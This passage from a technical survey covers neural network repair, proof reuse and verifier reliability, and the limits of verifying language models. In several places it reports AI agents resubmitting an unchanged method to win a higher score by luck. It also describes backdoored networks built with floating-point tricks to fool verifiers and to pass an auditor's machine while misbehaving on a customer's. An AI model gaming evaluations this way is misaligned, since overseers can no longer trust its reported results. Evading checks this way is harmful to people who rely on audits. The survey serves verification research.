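A fix can lower accuracy, as in the Christchurch study, or break a rule that used to hold. Broader comparisons find such side effects with many kinds of fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods for correcting misclassified images on five datasets. On average, methods that retrain the whole model raised accuracy by 0.17%, while those that change selected layers lowered it by 0.50% and those that change selected neurons lowered it by 1.01%. One retraining method, Editable Training, lowered accuracy by more than 10% on three of the five datasets.

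Average accuracy can rise even when a fix breaks many predictions, as long as it corrects more. You et al. therefore also measured the *negative flip rate*, the share of test inputs that the model got right before the fix and wrong after it. A method called Apricot made a network for colour images much harder to attack, but 5.4% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. HUDD was among the best methods for accuracy, but attacks on the digit network it repaired succeeded about 7% more often than before. No method achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct predictions.

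Correcting errors seems to trade off against avoiding new ones. *RepTran* (2026) presents a repair method for transformers that corrected up to 95.2% of the targeted errors. It corrected more than its competitors in all 18 comparisons, but it also tended to break more correct predictions. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) reports that when a repair was not allowed to break any correct prediction in the training or test data, it corrected very few errors, sometimes one or none.

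These studies define a fault as a wrong prediction. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, instead tested repairs against written rules. Their small networks classify requests for radiotherapy plans as suitable for automated planning or needing a physicist. Four rules determine the right answer. The training data for 18 networks contained planted flaws, such as a rule that never applied on its own. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights and repaired 16 of these networks, changing a median of three parameters.

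Nusrat and Nusrat then ran the repaired networks on about 420,000 requests. Fourteen of the 16 repairs broke no correct decisions, and the other two broke 2 and 18. They also tried a simple script that took the broken rule as input and added a detector for it to the network's least active units. The script broke correct decisions in 6 of the 18 networks, including 5,074 decisions in one network, probably because even the least active units contributed to other decisions. Both kinds of repair changed few weights, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much needs rechecking.

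### When an old proof still holds

Some fixes change the model's outputs only in a known region R. For instance, a clamp on the score for deep groundwater changes nothing where the groundwater is 5 metres deep or less. If the old model f satisfied a rule about single inputs everywhere, the new model f′ still satisfies it outside R, so the verifier only has to search R. For a patch made by REASSURE, R must include the narrow zone in which the patch fades out.

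A relational specification requires a wider check, because one input of a pair can lie in the patched region R and the other outside it. Suppose the specification is that f must never decrease as x grows, and f(x) = x for x from 0 to 10. A new rule then requires an output of at least 6 for x from 4 to 5, so a patch adds 2 to the output in that region. The patched function f′ rises from 6 to 7 inside R, so a check of pairs inside R finds no violation. But f′(5) = 7 and f′(6) = 6, which violates the specification. The old proof covers only pairs with both inputs outside R, so the verifier has to recheck every pair with at least one input inside R.

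For monotonicity, it is enough in this example to check the pairs inside R and the step at each edge, because if f′(a) ≤ f′(b) and f′(b) ≤ f′(c), then f′(a) ≤ f′(c). The output rises from 4 to 6 at the lower edge, which is allowed, but drops from 7 to 5 at the upper edge, which violates monotonicity. For an individual-fairness rule, the verifier has to compare each person in R with the versions of that person with a different gender or race, even if those versions lie far outside R.

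Retraining can change the output anywhere, so R is the whole domain. An old proof then carries over only if it had a margin and the engineer can bound the change. Suppose the old proof showed that an output is always at least 0.4 above its limit, and the fix changes only the final layer. If the feature vector entering this layer never has a length above 20, changing the output's weights by a vector of length d changes the output by at most 20d, so the rule still holds if d is at most 0.02. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this form for changes to the final layer.

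Sometimes the engineer changes the specification instead of the model. Relaxing a rule or shrinking the input domain keeps the proof valid. If the domain grows, a limit on how fast the output can change may be enough to extend the proof, as Cheng and Yan (2020) show in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*. In their example, the proved outputs lie between 1 and 8, and the permitted outputs between −10 and 10. Every new input is within 0.02 of the old domain, and the output changes by at most 100 per unit of distance. The new inputs can therefore widen the output range by at most 2 in each direction, to between −1 and 10, which is still permitted.

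### Starting from the old search tree

Even a proof that no longer holds can show the verifier where to split the problem. Branch and bound produces a tree of splits, and Ugare and colleagues' tool IVAN saves this tree together with the bound for each part. When the weights change, IVAN does the following:

1. It removes splits that barely improved the bounds last time.
2. It computes bounds with the new weights for the smallest parts in the remaining tree. It skips the larger parts, whose bounds were too loose before.
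3. If a part does not pass, it splits that part further, favouring the splits that helped most last time.

In a small example with two inputs and four ReLU units, a search from scratch takes nine bound computations. Starting from the five final parts of the old tree takes five, and removing one poor split first reduces this to three. A badly chosen tree wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the parts always cover the whole domain and every bound uses the new weights.

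The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a search from scratch. Values below 1 mean that it was slower.

| Change to the weights | Five image classifiers | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 16-bit integers | 1.87 to 4.43 | 9.5 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 1.25 to 2.02 | 3.1 |
| Random change of 2% in every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 | not tested |
| Random change of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 | not tested |
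| Random change of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 | not tested |

The largest speedup on a single problem was from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Easy problems sometimes took slightly longer because saving and loading the tree takes time.

None of these tests used a repaired network. Ugare and colleagues say that changing every weight by 2% alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does, which suggests that IVAN would also help after a small repair. IVAN is unlikely to help if the engineer retrains from new random weights, because the old splits would have little to do with the new network. It also requires the same architecture, so it can't be used after repairs that add units. Zhang and colleagues describe a later method that also estimates where a counterexample is likely, and uses that estimate to decide which parts of the old tree to visit.

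### Reusing bounds between layers

Cheng and Yan instead reuse the old proof's bounds for each layer. Suppose these bounds are sets of possible values, S₁, S₂ and so on, with the last set inside the permitted outputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks each layer separately to see whether the new weights still map Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁. If every check passes, the new network satisfies the rule. The checks can all run at the same time.

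If one layer fails, the verifier computes a larger set for that layer and carries it through the later layers until the result fits inside one of the old sets. If it never does, the verifier may have to check the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a 1/10-scale car that follows a track using a camera. They verified only the layers after the network's image-processing part. For four fine-tuned versions, re-verification took 4% to 38% of the original time. These figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation was larger. When the network stayed the same and only the domain grew, the check took 0.2% to 5% of the original time. They designed the method for very small changes to the weights, and after a larger repair the old sets would be less likely to fit the new network.

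*Proof templates* use a similar idea. A template is a set of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give permitted outputs. If the values for a new problem fall inside the template, the verifier can stop there. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied templates for many related problems on the same network. With a fixed choice of layers, verification was up to 1.91 times as fast where templates fitted often, but up to 14% slower where they rarely did. Templates worked best on networks trained to be provably robust. The paper's own tool tries 200 sample problems first and skips templates that are unlikely to save time. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed choice.

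A template depends only on the layers after it, so it stays valid if a repair changes only earlier layers. If the repair changes a later layer, the verifier has to prove the template again before using it. If the repair changes only the final layer, the old bounds on the features are still correct, and the verifier needs to recompute only the last step.

### Learned conflicts

A verifier can also save *conflicts*, which are combinations of unit states that it has ruled out. For example, it may have shown that no counterexample makes unit 1 inactive and unit 2 active. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a conflict remains valid for the same network if the new problem is narrower, for instance because it covers a smaller domain. Conflicts can't be reused after retraining, because the new weights may allow a counterexample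 with those states. The verifier relies on saved conflicts without checking them again, so they must be correct, unlike IVAN's saved splits, which are only suggestions and can safely be wrong.

Conflicts can therefore speed up the checks within one round, but they don't carry over to the next. Elsaleh and colleagues tested reusing conflicts on problems from the spacecraft-docking work of Mandal and colleagues. This reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds for the 491 problems in which the verifier had to divide the input region. It also made verification 1.35 times as fast on a second task, finding how far an image can change before its predicted class changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses the final parts of earlier search trees for successive problems on one network.

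### What to recheck in each round

An engineer can save time by running the quickest checks first:

1. *Stored counterexamples.* Running the new model on all of them takes very little time and shows whether the fix has undone an earlier one.
2. *Accuracy on held-out data.* Sun and colleagues include a limit on lost accuracy in their definition of a successful repair, and it makes sense to set this limit before seeing the results. Comparing predictions with the old model's also reveals newly broken ones. Using the same test data in every round makes the accuracy figure less reliable.
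3. *Every specification.* The engineer can skip one only if an argument like those above shows that its old proof still holds.
4. *The exported model file.* Converting a model to another format or rounding its weights can change its outputs, so the final proof should concern the file that the system will load.

The last check is especially important after a repair that introduces large weights. Between 1,024 and 2,048, the standard 16-bit floating-point format can represent only whole numbers, so a weight of 1,024.4 is rounded to 1,024. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore also ran their repaired networks in this format.

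### One specification for training and checking

Engineers often write the same rule twice, once as a penalty in the training code and once as a query for the verifier, and the two versions can differ by mistake. For example, if the training code rescales shaking to values between 0 and 1 but the query uses units of g, training reduces violations of one rule while the verifier checks another.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) presents a language in which the engineer writes each rule only once. A compiler translates the rule into queries for the verifier Marabou and into code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Daggitt and colleagues also want to use the same rule for training, but the 2022 version covers only verification and proof.

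Their example is a car that must stay on a road 6 units wide despite a changing crosswind and an inaccurate sensor. A network N with more than 20,000 units steers the car, using the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y. The proof in Agda shows that the car never leaves the road if the network satisfies

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

Marabou checks this rule. The absolute value requires two separate queries, one for each way of breaking the limit, and the compiler writes both.

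Vehicle also connects each proof to an exact model. It treats one file in the standard ONNX format as the official version of the network and detects changes with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the file has not changed, Agda can use the saved result without running Marabou again. Retraining changes the hash, so the old result cannot be mistaken for a proof about the new network. Engineers who use other tools can get much of this protection by storing the model file's hash with every verification result.

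## What does a final pass prove about the deployed system?

A final pass proves that one encoded model satisfies one formula on one domain. If f̂ is the model as the verifier represents it, X the domain and φ the specification, the pass means that

for all x ∈ X, φ(x, f̂(x)) holds.

Even after the verifier returns "proved", the safety of the deployed system depends on four other conditions. The deployed program must compute the same function as f̂, the verifier must have no bug that affects the result, the real inputs must stay within X, and φ must capture what people need from the model.

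### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze models using exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ equals 0. The numbers this format can represent near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ has no effect.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to break the guarantees of MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the class and tried tiny random variations of it. They tested 64 images on five ways of computing the same network, for 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they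 found a permitted change that altered the class, which the proof had ruled out. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

These images are at the limit of what the verifier can prove, and ordinary inputs usually have more margin. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three normally trained image classifiers with a more conservative certifier, which overestimates how sensitive a network is. Murray attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. The only false certificates were for perturbations of about two millionths or less.

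For engineers who train their own model, rounding is therefore a small risk unless the proof has almost no margin. A repair that ends exactly on the permitted limit, such as the lowered constant for Kumar's model, leaves no margin at all. A simple bound shows how much margin is enough. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · 6 × 10⁻⁸ · (the sum of their absolute values).

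For 101 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, this is 0.00006, so requiring a score of at most −0.0001 would cover the rounding in the sum.

### Networks built to mislead the verifier

Rounding is a more serious problem when someone else supplies the weights. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network with a unit that computes

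ω·B − ω + 1,

where ω is a huge number and B equals 1 on part of the domain. The network adds the 1 last, so the unit outputs 1 there. The solvers that MIPVerify relies on add the terms in a different order and get 0, so they overlook everything the unit does. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings with three solvers, and every run produced a false proof.

The unit then served as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel made the network shift every answer by one digit. An attacker could change the answer for every test image, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

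Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, so the unit is either always off, which disables the backdoor, or gives an output large enough for the solver to detect. In one network where the backdoor still worked, the verifier now detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The random changes did not affect accuracy. An auditor can safely approve the altered network instead of the original, whether the changes disable the backdoor or make it detectable. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to need other defences.

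Murray found a subtler attack, which adds a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and then subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For a classifier of colour images, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The certifier was itself formally verified and calculated with exact fractions, but these certificates were false because it assumed that the network also used exact arithmetic.

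Murray also describes attacks in which the computer running the network, rather than the input, triggers the backdoor. The backdoor activates when the network runs with a different precision or adds its terms in a different order. Such a network can pass every test on the auditor's machine but misbehave on the customer's.

### Checks that allow for rounding

A verifier can include rounding in its bounds. Murray's starting point is a simple robustness check. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a competitor, and let L be a limit on how much this lead can change per unit of distance. No change of size ε or less can then alter the answer if m > L·ε. Murray's version requires

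m > L·ε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding for every input within that distance. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, for example, the check passes as long as E is below 0.5.

How many certificates the check loses depends on the task and the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of digit images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.4% to 95.2%. For colour images it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, although using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 27.5%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the check lost no certificates, so running a small model in 64 bits may be the easiest way to limit the loss. The check correctly certified nothing on the networks with the added millions.

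Few tools do this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that a program can round away any error and get the same result on every machine. But such networks can be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition showed.

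Rounding matters less for counterexamples, because an engineer can run the deployed model on each one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a stricter version of this test. Earlier competitions let a counterexample miss the input constraints slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Now the input must meet its constraints exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof.

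### Bugs in verifiers

A bug can produce a false proof even when the method is sound in theory. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 26 small networks trained to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer everywhere around them. It keeps the 206 of these counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. In the two networks examined closely, these points were typically less than a thousandth away from inputs with the right answer.

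Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs that some networks were robust. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that handled average pooling layers correctly only if the pooling windows did not overlap or leave gaps. The developers fixed the library after seeing the test cases. An older version of Marabou gave false proofs for small vision transformers and for one network with a different activation function. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but did not find the exact cause.

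No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or the plain convolutional ones, so proofs for networks with unusual layers deserve more suspicion. The shared library also shows that agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if they share code.

Across all its benchmarks, the 2026 competition recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. An early version of a new tool, Agate, had 955. These counts combine the two faults, so they don't show how many proofs were false.

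### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. For the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] with the rule f(x) ≤ 1, the proof would begin by splitting the domain at x = 0. On the right half f(x) = x, so a counterexample would need x > 1, but the domain requires x ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives x + 1 > x + 1, which is impossible. The left half works the same way.

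The checker only has to confirm that the two parts cover the domain and that each contradiction is correct. It does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the inequalities, which is where most of the complicated code is. For larger networks, the proof lists many more parts, along with the multipliers to apply to the inequalities before adding them.

The competition's organizers want to make proofs mandatory in the long term. Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs are currently tied to particular verifiers, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Even a checked proof doesn't account for rounding in the deployed system if it describes the network in real numbers. The checker must also read the model file correctly, or the proof may be about the wrong formula.

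### Inputs outside the domain and incomplete rules

The domain in the earthquake study excluded two of the 7,291 sites in the study's dataset. A few lines of code can check whether each new input is within the domain's limits and withhold the prediction if it isn't.

This does not help if the input is inside the domain but wrong. Suppose the groundwater is 5.3 metres deep and a sensor records 4.9. The model may predict spreading without breaking the groundwater rule, because the rule applies to the recorded depth. If the sensor can be off by half a metre, the engineer should verify the rule for all recorded depths greater than 4.5 metres.

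The rules can be necessary but not sufficient, as in the earlier example of the model that never predicts spreading. A verifier cannot identify which rules are missing.

For images, even the main rule is hard to write. A car's camera system should recognize every pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for which pixel arrays show one. Engineers instead prove that small changes to particular images don't alter the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover images that differ by more than that. If the network misclassifies the original image, the proof only shows that it makes the same mistake on the slightly changed versions. Murray therefore counts an image only if it is certified and correctly classified.

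A limit on how much each pixel can change describes faint noise better than it describes fog or a rotated sign. Engineers can instead describe fog or rotation with a few parameters, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did for fog. The value of the proof then depends on how closely the artificial fog resembles real fog.

Robustness around many images does not rule out a backdoor either. Wurm formulates backdoor detection as a search for one trigger that works for all inputs. When the trigger's values come from a finite set, this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above robustness. So no manageable number of robustness checks can solve this problem in general, unless the levels of the hierarchy turn out to be the same.

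### Can proofs make AI safe in the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that formal verification cannot provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. A proof concerns a mathematical model, and nobody has models of biology or human behaviour precise enough to prove the absence of harm. Even with a good model, engineers would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and physical parts could still wear out or break.

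David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others defended the approach in a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI". They propose that developers write down a model of the world and a safety specification, then prove that the AI system meets the specification relative to that model. The world model can include uncertainty, so the proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on stated assumptions, which others can inspect and challenge.

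The cruise-control benchmark supports both sides. Because it assumes unrealistically strong brakes, a controller with a correct proof could still crash the car. But the assumption is a single number, which an engineer can read, measure and correct. The disagreement is mainly about how many systems are like this. For a controller with a few physical variables, a team can plausibly list and test every important assumption. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer for a system that acts among people, because the list would have to include how they respond.

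### Changes after release

New data cannot make a correct proof false, because the proof covers every input in the domain, however often each one occurs. A measured accuracy or a failure rate estimated from samples, by contrast, may no longer hold when the inputs change. But the inputs can move outside the domain, and the rule itself can become outdated. If a later earthquake caused spreading where the groundwater was 5.5 metres deep, Kumar's groundwater rule would be wrong there, and so would a model that provably follows it.

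Changed surroundings can invalidate a controller's certificate, as with the rockfall in the mine.

Weights can also change by accident, for instance when radiation flips a bit in memory. Wurm examines how hard it is to verify a network if each weight may take any value in a small range. As with repair, unknown weights in different layers multiply each other, which makes the problem much harder, even for networks with no ReLU units. In practice, detecting a change is simpler than proving that the network would tolerate it. The system can compare the hash of the loaded weights with the hash stored with the proof, at startup and at regular intervals.

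A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a system's assumptions or outputs while the system runs. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviews 46 studies and treats runtime verification and shielding as two of eight main approaches. It also lists limited real-world validation as one of the field's persistent gaps.

Monitors are well suited to checking a proof's assumptions. For the cruise controller, a monitor could compare the measured braking with the value assumed in the proof. For the earthquake model, it could check that each input lies in the domain the proof covers. Monitoring a relational rule takes more work, because the monitor has to run the model on other inputs for comparison.

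A monitor also needs a safe response and must trigger it early enough. The car's monitor could use the losing set from the controller's proof if the assumption about the brakes is right.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes "learning assurance" in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers have to show that converting or optimizing a trained model has not damaged its required properties, and they have to assess differences between the computers used for training and those used in operation. These requirements address the rounding gap. The guidance covers only models whose training ends before release.

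The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International began work on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to turn such aims into a development process for aviation. Aviation authorities already treat a software change as a change to an approved design, so a retrained network would need new evidence for everything the retraining might affect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for planned updates to medical devices that use AI. In guidance finalized in December 2024, it asks the manufacturer for a *predetermined change control plan* with three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one.

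The FDA's plan resembles verify-fix-verify in that the manufacturer sets the tests and pass marks before making the change. The tests usually measure performance on data, and the guidance does not require a formal proof. A manufacturer could still add one, for example by releasing a retrained model only if it passes the verifier.

### Proofs about a private model

A customer or regulator may want to check a proof about a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* allows this by showing that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

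*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robustness and fairness with a system called PANDA. The owner publishes a *commitment*, a short code that hides the weights but prevents the owner from switching to different ones later. The owner then computes linear bounds on the network's output and proves that they hold for the committed weights. Anyone can check this proof.

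Proving every step of the computation would take too long, so PANDA proves only that the result is valid. For example, the owner has to search for good straight lines above and below each unit's curve, but the proof only shows that the chosen lines bound the curve. For a ReLU, the upper line is on or above the curve throughout an interval if it is on or above the curve at both ends. PANDA needs four such comparisons at single points, and the method also works for smooth curves.

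The owner of a network with 2.9 million parameters needed 5 minutes to produce a robustness proof, and checking it took 10 seconds. An earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. The customer does not have to trust the owner's verifier, because a mistake in its bounds would make the proof fail.

Each robustness proof still covers only small changes to one public input. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital model whose risk prediction should not change when a patient's symptoms contain a typo or a synonym. The proof covers only a small box around the numbers that encode the text, and a synonym's encoding may lie outside that box.

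PANDA also works with whole numbers, so its proof applies to a rounded version of the network, which may differ slightly from the deployed one. The commitment alone does not show that the owner uses the committed model to answer customers. To show that, the owner would have to supply another zero-knowledge proof with each prediction, proving that the prediction came from the committed weights.

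## What remains of the workflow when a model is too large to verify?

Engineers can still look for failures in a large language model, retrain it and test it again, but no current verifier can prove that a rule holds for every prompt. They can test the model on random prompts to bound how often it fails, or check each output as the model produces it.

### Why proofs about the whole model are out of reach

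One obstacle is size. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, while current language models have billions. Their architecture, the transformer, is also hard to bound, because its attention layers multiply computed values by each other. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain the difficulty. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two flat upper bounds on their product are valid:

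qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, but the first upper bound, 1 + q − k, gives 3. The second, 1 − q + k, is exact there but equally loose at the opposite corner. An earlier method always used the first. Liu, Zhang and Zhao take the smaller of the two, which equals 1 + q − k − ReLU(2(q − k)), so they can apply existing techniques for bounding ReLUs. They tested this on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text. The only property they checked was that small changes to the numbers encoding some of the words do not change the result. They say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

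The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case. They propose approximating the transformer by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states that existing tools can analyse. However, their construction covers only one attention layer and needs the model's output for every pair of strings up to a chosen length, and the number of pairs also grows exponentially with that length.

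Many of the most important rules also have no formula. For example, whether a false statement is dishonest depends on what information the model has. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification either. They replace such a rule with an *oracle*, a program that accepts or rejects each response. Any proof is then about the oracle's decisions, including its mistakes.

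### What researchers have bounded formally

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so a specification can limit the probability of a forbidden response to a given prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues' tool BEAVER computes sound bounds on this probability. It builds a tree of possible responses, one token at a time, and always extends the most probable unfinished one. The oracle then classifies each finished response. Suppose the permitted responses found so far have a total probability of 0.7 and the forbidden ones 0.2. The remaining 0.1 belongs to responses not yet classified, which may be permitted or forbidden, so the probability of a permitted response lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

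Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the model gives a permitted response less than 90% of the time, and "safe" otherwise. They tested five models on prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. For each task, the table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe or left undecided.

| Model and parameters | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
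|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes to check. The models are far larger than any in the verification competition, but the results are much narrower. Each covers one prompt and responses of at most 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows quickly with length. "Safe" is also a weak guarantee, because the model may still give a forbidden response up to one time in ten. For toxicity, the oracle is itself a neural network.

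A third task tested whether models reveal private email addresses. The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, so Wadhwa and colleagues could also conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the larger set are risky for each of the five models.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches a similar tree but looks only for harmful responses. Its method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but never that it is safe. In one test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and could only show that the probability of one was below 5.2%. With the same computation, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a prompt given to Microsoft's Phi-4, the best lower bound was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which proves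 that a harmful response is possible but not that anyone is likely to see one.

*BlockCert* (2025) describes another kind of bound. It replaces the layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with extracted approximations and measures the error of each on a set of prompts. A computer-checked theorem combines these errors into a bound for the whole model. Because the errors are measured only on those prompts, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

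### Bounding the failure rate with tests

When a proof is infeasible, engineers can state the specification over a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of requiring a model's response to be safe with probability at least 0.99 for a prompt drawn from a stated distribution. To check this, engineers draw independent prompts from that distribution, count the failures and compute a confidence interval.

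The calculation is simple if there are no failures. Suppose the model fails with probability p on a random prompt. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be less than δ. After n passes, an engineer can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Since ln(20) is about 3, this gives the earlier limit of roughly 3/N at 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 0.16%.

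A cycle of fixes needs a stricter calculation, because each round has its own chance of producing a false bound. With a 5% chance in each of ten rounds, the chance of at least one false bound could be 40% or more. Using δ/10 in each round keeps the total chance at or below 5%. With 3,000 fresh tests per round, the bound becomes ln(200)/3,000, or about 0.18%, and the ten rounds use 30,000 tests. If the team doesn't know how many rounds it will need, it can use δ/(k(k + 1)) in round k. These values never add up to more than δ, and the bound in the tenth round is about 0.26%.

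The limit on the failure rate also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. The paper acknowledges that the inequality can greatly overestimate the failure rate, which could lead developers to abandon a model that is safe enough. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the inequality limits the failure rate to 2.2% instead of 0.1%.

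Even the tighter formula helps little with very rare failures. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A model that fails once in a million prompts would very probably pass 3,000 tests, but it would fail about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. The failures may also lie in a small region, like the strip that the grid test missed in the earthquake study, and an attacker may find it.

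### Why used tests lose their force

The formula assumes that nobody used the tests to build or choose the model. A model that has memorized good answers to 3,000 test prompts and fails on all others would pass every test, but its true failure rate would be almost 100%. Retraining on failed tests is a milder version of the same problem, because the model may have learned those cases without learning the rule.

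A complete proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers the whole domain no matter how engineers trained the model. In verify-fix-verify, they can train on every counterexample and then check the same specification on the same domain again, while a team that relies on tests needs new prompts each round.

Using a test to choose among models also makes its results less reliable, even if no model was trained on it. If 150 candidates each fail on 0.1% of prompts, about seven of them will pass a test of 3,000 prompts by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose fixes for language models and kept the best of roughly 150. They note that this selection biases the score of the chosen fix upwards. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by luck.

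If the 150 candidates existed before anyone drew the tests, dividing δ by 150 corrects for choosing among them and raises the bound to about 0.27%. If the tests influenced the candidates, the bound has to hold for every model the process could have produced. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives such a bound for "judges", models that decide whether another model's response is safe. The bound holds even if a team chooses the judge after seeing the sample, but it is looser for judges that take more information to describe.

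These bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the tests. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), models answered a question only if their stated confidence was above a threshold. When thresholds set on science questions to limit errors to 20% were applied to questions that invite common misconceptions, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that engineers also have to estimate an agent's failure rates from new runs after every update. It adds that the standard formulas require independent draws, which data from real use are not.

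### Do fixes carry over to new situations?

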